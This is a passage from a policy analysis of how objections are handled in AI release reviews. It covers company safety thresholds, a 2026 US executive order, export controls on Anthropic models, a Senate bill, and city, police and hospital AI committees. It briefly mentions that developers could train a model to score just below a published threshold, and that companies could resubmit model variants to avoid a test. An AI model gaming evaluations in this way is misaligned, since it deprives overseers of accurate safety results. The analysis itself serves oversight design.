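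A threshold catches only problems that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's pause in July followed failures that its existing tests had missed and that it noticed only during limited use by staff. The company then built new tests from those failures. The published thresholds also don't cover GPT-6.1 Astra's fault, because they concern what a model can do, and the fault was in how Astra behaved. OpenAI cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but it hasn't published the bar or said whether it set the bar before the tests.

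Thresholds also leave out harms below a certain size. The *Preparedness Framework* is meant for dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, applies to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that might cause 20 deaths would fall below both thresholds, so a person would have to raise the objection.

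Chance can determine whether a model near a threshold reaches it. Suppose a rule delays any model that solves at least half of 20 hacking tasks. A model that solves 60% of such tasks on average will still avoid the delay about 13% of the time, while one that solves only 45% will be delayed about 41% of the time. With 100 tasks, those error rates fall to roughly 2% and 18%. If the company can submit three slightly different versions of the more dangerous model and use the lowest score, its chance of avoiding a delay under the 20-task rule rises from 13% to about 34%. The review process therefore needs a rule about repeated tests, as well as one about repeated appeals of objections.

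OpenAI can override its safety advisers more quietly than it can relax its safeguards. Its leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice without announcing it, although employees may ask for a summary of what the group recommended. If OpenAI wants to relax its safeguards because a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, the *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to confirm the release rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly and still keep stronger safeguards than the rival. OpenAI therefore needs evidence to relax its safeguards, and doing so may damage its reputation.

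But a company can get past a threshold in less visible ways. OpenAI combines test scores with a "holistic judgment", so people who want a release can argue about what the scores mean. It can also decide what safeguards a level requires after a model has reached that level, as it did with Astra. A company can also rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. An executive who would be embarrassed to overrule a respected colleague may find it easier to approve a revised policy.

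A designer can make these routes harder to use. A change to a threshold could apply only to models whose testing hasn't begun, so that nobody can change it for a model that has just crossed it. Crossing a threshold could automatically start a stay, with people outside the product team deciding when it ends. Any reviewer could also start one short stay for a danger that the tests don't cover. At OpenAI, the board's committee is the obvious body to hear both kinds of stay, provided the company must notify it as soon as one begins.

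## Handling objections in government reviews before release

A company's own reviewers depend on the company for their information and often for their jobs. Government testers are more independent and may know things about foreign hackers that no company knows. But a government objection can take a model away from customers who have no say. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary pre-release review of powerful models. Officials had objected to models from two companies by other means before the details were due.

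### The executive order of 2 June

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with models that are good at hacking. It gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks.

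The agencies had to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

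The 30 days come before release to those partners, not the public. Because the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts, the public could wait much longer than a month. But a developer that gives the government access while it finishes its own tests might lose no time.

Testers' objections under this framework are advisory. The order gives testers no power to extend the 30 days or stop a release, and its section on frontier models can't be used as authority to require licensing or clearance. If the government hasn't finished its review after 30 days, the developer can still release the model. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warn that companies that refuse to take part may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

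The ban on licensing limits only what officials can do under that one section. The order preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws, so an agency that could already require licences kept that power. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue to hold the government to 30 days.

Classifying the tests makes the rules harder to predict. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the government may be able to widen or narrow its review without telling the public. A developer can ask about its own model, but outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats two similar models alike.

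### How 90 days became 30

A draft from May would have given the government 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony hours beforehand (The Washington Times, 2026). He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (PBS). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

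Some in the industry wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the final 30 days a "minor win" for Sacks and the industry, because the rest of the order had barely changed. The companies don't seem to have been united in opposing the draft, since several had planned to send executives to the May signing. Some commentators, however, thought any voluntary scheme was too weak for such dangerous models.

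The right length of a review depends on how quickly testers find problems. Suppose they find 60% of serious flaws in 30 days, and that each day they find the same fraction of the flaws that remain. They would then find about 35% in 14 days and 94% in 90.

| Change in the window | Extra days | Extra flaws found | Worth it if the expected harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 14 to 30 days | 16 | 25% | The cost of about 63 days' delay |
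| From 30 to 90 days | 60 | 34% | The cost of about 179 days' delay |

The last column is the extra days divided by the extra share of flaws found. The expected harm is the harm from releasing the model with no review, and the calculation assumes the developer fixes whatever the testers find. With these invented numbers, a model that might help someone shut down a power grid could easily justify a 90-day review, while one that barely passes the threshold might not justify 30 days. A single review window for all covered models will be too long for some and too short for others. The 30 days look more like a compromise between 14 and 90 than an estimate of how long testing takes.

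### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to stop two models that Anthropic had launched days before. It sent the company an "is-informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which tells a specific business that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models, anywhere in the world.

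The restriction on foreigners covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports. Anthropic had no easy way to separate customers by nationality. So it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

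Anthropic said the letter cited national security authorities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government didn't publish the letter, so outsiders had to rely largely on the company's description. Later in June, the department allowed Anthropic to release the models to certain trusted partners.

Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the controls lasted 18 days, which matches the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick referred to an official evaluation of the "diversion risks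 now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who shouldn't have them. His wording suggests that the risk had fallen, perhaps because of changes Anthropic made while working with the government.

The episode was shorter than the 30-day review in the executive order, so its length alone isn't a strong reason to criticize it. The timing did more damage, because customers who have already moved work to a new model lose it without warning, whereas they can keep using an older product if they hear that a launch will be a month late.

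### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Later in June, OpenAI received a request from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before anyone else. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

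The offices cited security. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards. Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick the day before the report. Lutnick wanted to know that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Taken literally, that requires unanimity, so any agency that counts as relevant could hold up the model just by not finishing its tests.

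Altman told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, and hoped to make GPT-5.6 widely available a couple of weeks after the limited launch. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. It was already working with officials before the order to Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment can't fully explain its cooperation, but refusing would have been harder after 12 June.

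| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Form | Binding licence requirement | Request |
| When | Days after launch | Before launch |
| Stated reason | National security | Security |
| Who had access meanwhile | No customers at first, then certain partners | Partners the government approved |
| Length | 18 days | About two weeks, if Altman's hope was right |

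OpenAI's customers probably faced less disruption because the government previewed the model and could object while there was still time to change the launch plan. That is a good reason for developers to show models to a reviewer early, whether or not the rules require it.

### The security case

Officials had a serious reason to act. If a model can find unknown flaws in software and build attacks on them, a spy or criminal may need access for only a few days. Withdrawing the model later won't repair a system they have already entered. Suppose there is a 2% chance that two or three weeks of open access would lead to an attack costing $20 billion, which makes the expected harm $400 million. If holding back the model costs its developer and customers $10 million a day, an 18-day delay costs $180 million and is worthwhile, even though an attack would probably never have happened.

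The lack of finished rules doesn't by itself make the objections unreasonable. The framework wasn't due until August, and both companies had models ready in June. Waiting for the framework before objecting would have meant letting the companies release their models before it was in place.

There are also reasons to keep parts of a security review secret. Hostile governments might learn from a published threshold what American agencies can detect, and developers could train a model to score just below it. A strict deadline could push testers to clear a model they don't yet understand. The government did respond to new information, since it let some partners back in and then dropped the controls on Anthropic altogether.

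### The case against licensing without rules

Critics can reply that the government had created a licensing system in practice. An order issued on 2 June disclaimed compulsory licensing, but by the end of the month one developer had needed a licence to keep offering its models to foreigners, and another was waiting for officials to approve its first customers. Neither could look up the standard it had to meet. Mayer Brown calls the use of export controls on access to models "unprecedented" and says that it raises uncertainty for the whole industry.

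That uncertainty affects companies that never receive a letter. Developers have little choice about joining a voluntary review if skipping it could mean losing their product a few days after launch. A small company with no contacts in Washington may not know whom to ask. When two developers receive different treatment and nobody publishes the reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the difference was justified or a favour.

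A false stop can also harm security. Axios notes that American developers compete with increasingly capable Chinese models that anyone can download. Customers who lose access to one model may switch to another with weaker safeguards, and defenders can no longer use the withdrawn model to find flaws in their own systems.

Much of the dispute is about procedure. In a statement that appears in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

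The critics seem to have the better argument on procedure. The danger can justify stopping a model at once on thin evidence, but it doesn't justify rules that leave open who reviews the stop, when they must do so and what result would end it. The government could publish those details while keeping the test questions secret, and it could show the classified reasons for a stop to company staff with security clearance.

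### What officials paid to object

The two objections took the officials very little effort. The Commerce Department had to prepare a letter and get the Secretary's signature, while the White House offices only had to ask. The companies and their customers bore nearly all the burden of the delay.

Suppose, in the price formula from earlier, that a delay costs others $90 million, the agency spends $100,000 of staff time, and its officials feel half of any harm to the public as their own loss. If they give no weight to the cost of delay, they will object whenever the expected harm is above $200,000. The threshold should be $90.1 million, about 450 times higher. Fear of blame lowers the officials' threshold further, because people are more likely to remember who approved a disastrous model than to notice that a safe one arrived late.

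Charging the agency a fee would do little good, since taxpayers would pay it. Involving officials who also care about delay would help more. If they also felt half the cost of delay, they would object only when the expected harm exceeded $90.2 million, which is almost exactly the right threshold. Trump's worry about losing ground to China probably already creates some pressure to avoid delay. The order also lists the Commerce Department among the agencies to consult, which BGR identifies as a change from the draft. The department's job includes promoting American business, although it was also the department that stopped Anthropic.

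Written reasons from officials, like those the hospital's board could ask of an objector, would help here too, especially if they had to state which customers the restriction must cover. With that requirement, officials might have realized on 12 June that a ban on foreign nationals would shut out everyone.

Under the letter to Anthropic, the models stayed restricted until the department changed its mind, so the company had to persuade officials. A suspensive objection with a deadline would instead have required officials to show that the danger remained. For a model with exceptional hacking ability, allowing release whenever officials miss the deadline may be too risky. A missed deadline could instead pass the decision to a named person outside the department, with access limited to trusted partners in the meantime.

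Anthropic had no quick, independent appeal. US export law largely exempts such decisions from the usual rules for court review of agencies, so the company's practical option was to persuade the department that had issued the letter. OpenAI had even less to appeal against, because it had received a request rather than a formal decision. One solution would be for a few judges or retired officials with clearance to see classified evidence to hear appeals, provided they had technical help and could rule within days.

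### One senator's objection to the AI Safety Board bill

Congress could have replaced these improvised objections with a procedure set in law. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models, compared with 30 days under Trump's order.

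On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Belmore, citing Warner's office, reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. A senator can object in a sentence without giving a reason, so making the objection takes almost no effort.

Cruz's objection blocked only the shortcut. The Senate could still debate the bill and vote on it in the usual way, but that takes scarce time and normally needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The timing made the objection more powerful, because Warner expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November, five weeks later. The same objection in a quiet week in spring might have caused a much shorter delay.

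Other senators were discussing a stronger measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have let the government block dangerous models, placed a duty of care on developers and overridden state AI laws. Combining these measures may win support from companies that want a single national rule, but it also gives people more reasons to object, since someone who wants the blocking power may oppose losing state protections. On the same day as Cruz's objection, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that cross-party talks had stalled and that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the election.

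Warner promised to keep pushing. The clearest sign of movement since then is a bipartisan caucus formed in November to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). A caucus can help members find common ground, but it can't pass a law or hold back a model's release.

### The White House accord

While Warner's bill was failing in the Senate, Trump was meeting technology executives at the White House. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with him that day on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and promised to try to prevent their tools from hacking into other systems.

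*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". An auditor who finds a fault can report it, and a board committee can then tell managers to delay a release if the company has given it that authority. The auditor's objection is therefore advisory, whereas a constitution, to which Trump compared the accord, normally gives someone the power to stop someone else. Objecting may also cost auditors money if they depend on the company for fees, because being too strict could lose them the next contract.

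The accord has some advantages over the June objections. Companies can prepare for an audit, and a regular examination is less likely to shut down a product overnight. Board members can also act on problems unrelated to hacking, which the executive order doesn't cover. The accord's effect will depend on whether companies publish the auditors' findings and how they respond to bad ones.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) gives reasons why the public might want more than promises. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who attended the meeting, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. These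 donations aren't evidence that money shaped the accord, and the government had asked OpenAI to hold back a model three months earlier. But the donations make published criteria more valuable, because without such criteria nobody can rule out favouritism.

At the meeting Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

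Those consultations could bring in objections that the NSA's tests would miss, such as a hospital's fear that it couldn't repair its systems in time. These objections will be much more useful if someone has to answer them before a release. Otherwise, a hospital and a developer may both state their views, but only the developer will be able to act on its own.

### Testing in Britain

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release. Levi and colleagues describe its role as more institutionalised than the American framework, but developers still take part voluntarily. The institute therefore can't stop a release on its own. If it finds a danger, it has to persuade the developer to wait or fix the fault.

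Regular work with developers may make that persuasion easier, because both sides can agree on the tests and the handling of confidential information well before launch. It doesn't help when a developer refuses to take part or rejects the findings. In June 2026 the United States had the opposite problem, since it could stop a model within a day but had not finished designing the tests for deciding when to do so.

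## Handling objections in city, police and hospital AI reviews

In June 2026, officials in Washington delayed three models, and everyone involved knew which ones. A city or large hospital group may have hundreds of ordinary tools to review, and a tool can wait for months without anyone objecting to it.

### Why queues form

Suppose a hospital group's AI committee receives 10 cases a month and clears 8. The backlog grows by 2 a month, so 24 cases are waiting after a year. A case that arrives then will wait about three months, even if every member would approve it immediately.

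If half the cases are low-risk and skip the full committee, only 5 a month reach it, which leaves 3 of its 8 monthly places spare. Twelve of the 24 waiting cases can leave the queue at once, and the committee can use the spare places to clear the other 12 in four months. It should keep some spare places after that, because cases don't arrive evenly. If it receives 4 cases one month and 12 the next, the average matches its capacity, but 4 places go unused in the first month and 4 cases have to wait in the second.

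In the earlier example of 14-day stays, the direct delay to disputed cases added at most 4.2 days to the average review, which is small beside a three-month queue. But objections also take up meeting time, which delays other cases. Suppose the committee meets for five hours a month and spends 30 minutes on an undisputed case and an hour on a disputed one. Without disputes, it could clear all 10 of the month's cases. If members dispute a quarter of them, the average rises to 37.5 minutes and the committee clears only 8. The disputes then cause the whole queue, although most of the cases waiting in it are undisputed.

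A committee that counted only the days an objection was formally open would underestimate the delay objections cause. It would attribute a few days to objections and the other three months to a lack of time. It might do better to have two members meet the objector and the sponsor between meetings and bring back only the issues they can't settle.

Sending low-risk cases elsewhere can also leave the committee with a higher share of disputed cases. If all the disputes concern the 5 cases that remain, half of those take an hour, and the committee uses 225 of its 300 minutes. It still keeps up with new cases, but clearing the backlog takes about seven months instead of four. Raising the price of objections would also shorten the queue, at the risk of more false passes. Taking low-risk cases off the agenda avoids most of that risk if someone can reliably identify them.

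### San Diego's 300 surveillance tools

San Diego passed its surveillance technology ordinance in August 2022, after a controversy over streetlight cameras whose use the city hadn't disclosed, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). The City of San Diego's *Ordinance O-21762* requires city staff to write an impact report and a use policy for each tool and submit them to the Privacy Advisory Board before asking the City Council for approval. The board consists of community volunteers, and its objections are advisory because the council makes the final decision.

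Tools already in use needed the same review within a year. KPBS (2023), the local public broadcaster, reported that departments had identified more than 300 of them, including software for sending email newsletters. The list also included body-worn cameras, emergency dispatch systems and rubbish collectors' GPS devices, according to Government Technology. The board didn't meet until March 2023, and by July, 11 months after the ordinance passed, no tool had completed the process.

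The city was supposed to pause any tool that missed the deadline, but this gave departments little reason to hurry because the council was unlikely to switch off emergency dispatch over unfinished paperwork. On 18 July 2023 the council voted unanimously to move the deadline to September 2026 (KPBS, 2023). A separate, earlier deadline for the most intrusive tools would have been easier to enforce, because the city could have paused a few of them without endangering anyone.

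Much of the work came before the board could object. The police first had to present about 70 tools to the public. Governing reported that separate meetings for each tool in each of the nine council districts would have come to more than 600. Holding one every weekday would have taken nearly two and a half years. The department wanted to hold one main meeting for all the tools and broadcast it live to the other eight districts, but a critic said this would defy the spirit of the ordinance. Meetings on groups of similar tools might have been a fair compromise, especially as some earlier meetings had drawn few people.

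Ike Anyanetu, who chaired the board, calculated that the city could meet the new deadline by reviewing seven or eight tools a month, according to StateScoop. His figure left out new purchases and the yearly evaluation that every approved tool needs, which *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years* (Wray, 2023) describes. If all 300 tools had passed, the evaluations alone would have averaged 25 a month.

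KPBS (2024) found that a year after the extension, departments had still sent few tools to the board, and some of the board's seats were vacant. Filling the seats would have helped later, but more tools were waiting in the departments than at the board. Departments could keep using unreviewed tools until 2026, so they had little reason to rush.

The council shortened the queue by requiring review of fewer things. In 2023 it excluded administrative software from the definition of surveillance technology. In January 2024 it limited reviews further at the request of Mayor Todd Gloria. Courthouse News reports that the board lost the right to review security cameras at public facilities, the work of city staff on federal task forces, and a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also access.

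Gloria had also proposed giving the board less time for each review, according to KPBS's *Gloria pushes for substantial changes to San Diego's surveillance technology rules* (2023). Lilly Irani, a professor in the coalition behind the ordinance, called the result "an entirely rewritten ordinance". The board's leaders were more diplomatic in *Amendments to the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (Anyanetu and Parsi, 2023), welcoming the aim of making the process clearer and fitting it to the city's purchasing procedures.

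Exempting newsletter software from review does the public almost no harm. A police database that a federal agency can search is much harder to call low-risk, but exempting it shortens the review queue just as much. A department under pressure to reduce a backlog may therefore push for exemptions that have little to do with risk.

Departments also decide whether a new tool counts as surveillance technology. In spring 2026 the board learned of a police contract for Flock Nova, a data platform, that nobody had told it about. Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reports that Tim Blood, who now chairs the board, wants members to have a formal role in deciding which tools count. To avoid creating another queue, departments could send the board a paragraph about each new tool, and the chair could have a week to ask for a full review.

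### Oakland's yearly reports

Oakland, also in California, adopted a similar ordinance in May 2018. The members listed in the *Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda Packet* (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2023) represent council districts, the council at large and the mayor. The commission advises, and the City Council decides whether a tool's benefits outweigh its costs. An earlier proposal (City of Oakland, 2017) would also have let individuals go to court, so enforcement wouldn't have depended only on officials.

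Oakland's 2021 amendments banned the city from using predictive policing and biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition (City of Oakland, 2021). A ban saves the commission from arguing about each new product of that kind, but it also blocks any that might have been worth having. It therefore makes most sense where members would reject nearly every proposal anyway.

Most of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's routine work now concerns tools that the council has already approved, because staff must report on each one every year. Its *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) for 4 June includes reports on thermal cameras for police helicopters and on a database for violence prevention. It also includes a report on livestream transmitters that the police didn't use in 2025, for which a one-line notice would probably have been enough.

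Reports can arrive late even when nobody disputes them. A police memo on a crime database, dated 12 May 2025, appears in the *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet* (2025) for 6 November, almost six months later. The memo covers 2024, so any problem it revealed could have continued for most of 2025. The dates don't show whether the staff or the commission caused the delay.

The commission can set aside one doubtful item so that it doesn't delay the others. Minutes in its *Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda Packet* (2025) for September show that members approved a group of annual reports in one unanimous vote but left out the report on the ATF, the federal firearms agency.

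The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission seems to spend little time on disagreements over routine matters. Its *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda* (2026) includes draft minutes for June that record 5–0 votes on several motions, one of them without discussion. The commission could put items like these on a list and approve them in one vote, after removing any that a member asks to take off.

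### How West Midlands Police used advice

West Midlands Police, which serves Birmingham and the surrounding area, has far fewer cases. Since 2019 a volunteer committee has reviewed projects from the force's Data Analytics Lab. Its members include lawyers, data scientists and people who know the local community. They advise the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner who oversees the force, either of whom can ignore the advice.

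The committee can advise approving a project, approving it with minor or major changes, or rejecting it. It can also ask for more information or suggest a new course for a project already in use. It reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020, according to *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022). Oswald chairs the committee and acknowledges that this role could make the paper's assessment too favourable.

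Individual outcomes are easier to establish than an approval or rejection rate. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, including committee members, police staff and community representatives, for *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*. They found that no public document systematically records whether the force followed the committee's advice on each project.

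The clearest rejection was of Most Serious Violence, a national project to predict who would commit serious violence. Its precision was 38% at best, so at least 62 of every 100 people it flagged were flagged wrongly. The committee advised against it in July 2020, also citing weak safeguards against heavy-handed policing. The project didn't go ahead, partly for that reason. A police interviewee recalled that the committee had rejected even a claimed precision of 54% as too low. The objection was probably right, since the interviewee also recalled that an error in the code meant the true figure was much lower.

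More often, the force changed a project and kept it. A model that predicts which offenders will commit serious crimes had used records of stop-and-searches that found nothing. The Lab removed those records, and a police interviewee said the model remained as accurate as before. *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* shows that the committee's successor considered a chatbot for non-emergency calls several times. The force then made the chatbot tell callers that they weren't speaking to a person and gave them a way to reach one. The chatbot is now in use. The panel also reviewed a model for stalking cases and asked to see it again after further work.

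Officials sometimes refused members' requests. In 2020 a member wanted outside legal advice on a project about modern slavery. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020) records the reply that the police's own lawyers had already advised and that it wasn't clear what a separate opinion would add. The Lab also stops some projects itself. It abandoned a plan to predict community tension after failing to link reports of tension with violence. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) records that the committee praised the decision and gave no advice.

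These cases suggest the police took the advice seriously, but most of the evidence comes from people inside the process. One police interviewee couldn't remember ignoring a recommendation. A committee member thought some revisions hadn't addressed the problem, and another couldn't tell whether the advice made a difference.

The committee can also miss problems. By 2022 the precision of the offender model had fallen to 38%, the same figure that had counted against Most Serious Violence. Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the fall in the minutes of the November 2022 meeting or any later one. Members may have discussed it without the minutes recording it, but a volunteer who receives a thick technical paper every few months could easily overlook one number.

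Advice can have more force than the rules give it. A senior police interviewee complained that tools the Lab had built weren't in use because staff were waiting for the committee's permission, which it has no power to give or refuse. In effect, staff had given the committee a veto, even without a formal objection.

The committee normally meets every three months, which can lengthen these waits. If the Lab takes two weeks to answer a question, members may not discuss the answer for another eleven weeks. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 06.07.22* (2022) mention a drone project on which members had asked for more information. The reply was incomplete because the minutes had arrived late. The members' question was a reasonable objection, but the late minutes caused a delay unrelated to its merits.

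Short extra meetings can help. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Interim Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that committee members met online in January 2025 to discuss a single proposal for AI road safety cameras. They gave no formal advice because the project had no funding, and asked to see it again if it was funded. A busier committee could require confirmed funding before it reviews any proposal, but its advice would then come later, when changes are harder to make.

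### Six months for a low-risk prototype

Sorting cases by risk doesn't help much if they all still go to a committee. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026) is a study of a global financial company, called FinCo in the paper. The researchers, who work with the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, interviewed 17 of the company's leaders in 2025.

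FinCo already used risk ratings to decide which committee reviewed a proposal. Regional committees met monthly to review low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to review high-risk ones. But low-risk proposals didn't move any faster. A prototype of a low-risk AI agent that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval.

Employees also needed approval from both the legal team and a review committee just to use FinGPT, an internal chatbot that FinCo had built for safe experiments. FinGPT kept logs, blocked outgoing internet traffic and automatically masked personal details. Outside the review committees, the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each applied their own criteria, much like the stacked committees that Stanford Law School's essay criticises.

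Objections may have caused some of the delay. On FinCo's committees, people who worried about risk consistently outnumbered those who argued for new projects. But van der Meulen and colleagues don't say how much of the six months was spent waiting for a meeting and how much was spent arguing at one, and they attribute the delay mostly to fixed schedules and the number of proposals. If, for example, the prototype spent five months waiting and one under discussion, limiting objections could have saved at most a month.

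Frustrated teams at FinCo went back to unapproved AI tools, and such use became more widespread than before the company set up the committees. This bypass undid part of what the reviews were for. A team that uses an unapproved chatbot gets no review, so slow reviews of harmless tools can lead to false passes as well as false stops.

FinCo's board ordered a redesign, but van der Meulen and colleagues don't report how long approvals took afterwards. They cite earlier research in which other organisations halved the average time for complex decisions. Those organisations had well-developed "minimum viable policy" practices, which rely on a few principles instead of long rulebooks. Companies that were already well run may have found such practices easier to adopt, so a hospital shouldn't expect to halve its own times by copying them.

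Another heavily regulated organisation in the study let low-risk projects go ahead without committee review if they used approved tools. Medium-risk projects could use platforms with built-in controls, and only high-risk ones went to the full committee. Staff sorted projects by risk using a short form that reviewers could read at any time, so nobody had to wait for a meeting. The organisation also checked later whether the projects' risk had changed.

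### Risk tiers in hospitals

Hospitals are starting to publish how they review AI, but it is hard to tell from the figures how fast the reviews are. CommonSpirit, a system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and other fields. It has rejected 17 proposed uses, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). Without the number of proposals, we can't tell how strict the committee is. A committee of that size also uses a lot of staff time, since a one-hour discussion takes 25 hours across its members.

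Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, chose to make each existing board committee responsible for AI in its own area rather than create a separate AI committee. Teams from several departments evaluate proposals and aim to get from an idea to a decision within 30 days. The American Hospital Association doesn't report how often they meet this target or whether low-risk tools take less time than high-risk ones.

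Spreading the work over several groups increases capacity only if each case goes to one of them. In ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government report, three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Cases should move faster if those bodies divide them, but if every body has to approve every case, each tool has to wait in one queue after another.

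*Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, a guide for medical institutions, sorts proposals into three tiers by patient safety, legal classification and data sensitivity. Scheduling, supply and paperwork tools go in the lowest tier if they don't directly influence clinical decisions. Their sponsors notify the committee and continue without a full review. Tools that influence a clinician's decision go in a higher tier.

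This could remove a large and growing part of the workload, because billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI in ONC's report. But a tool's purpose is only a rough guide to its risk. A scheduling tool makes no clinical decisions, but if it double-books patients who seem likely to miss appointments, it could make the same people wait every time. The form used to sort proposals should therefore include a question about who would be worse off if the tool made mistakes.

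A clear list of required information would help with the remaining cases. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2024) counts predictability about that information as one benefit of good governance. If a vendor knows from the start that the committee wants results for patients over eighty, a member is less likely to have to object to get them, and the case is less likely to need a second meeting.

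Someone other than the sponsor should check how cases are sorted into risk tiers, since the sponsor gains most from a low rating. Random checks alone won't find many individual mistakes. If 60 low-risk cases skip the committee in a year and 3 of them belong in a higher tier, a check of 6 random cases has about a 27% chance of including any of the 3.

The notice sent to the committee offers a better safeguard. Any member could have a week to request full review of a low-risk case by naming a specific harm. If members did this for one in ten of the 5 cases that skip the committee each month, and each review took an hour, the committee would use 255 of its 300 minutes. It could still keep up with new cases, and members could object to any tool, including those the full committee never discusses.

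## Checking whether an objection rule works

If a hospital lets any member request a full review of a low-risk tool, a year later it will want to know whether anyone used that right and whether it helped. An audit can partly answer these questions.

### What to record

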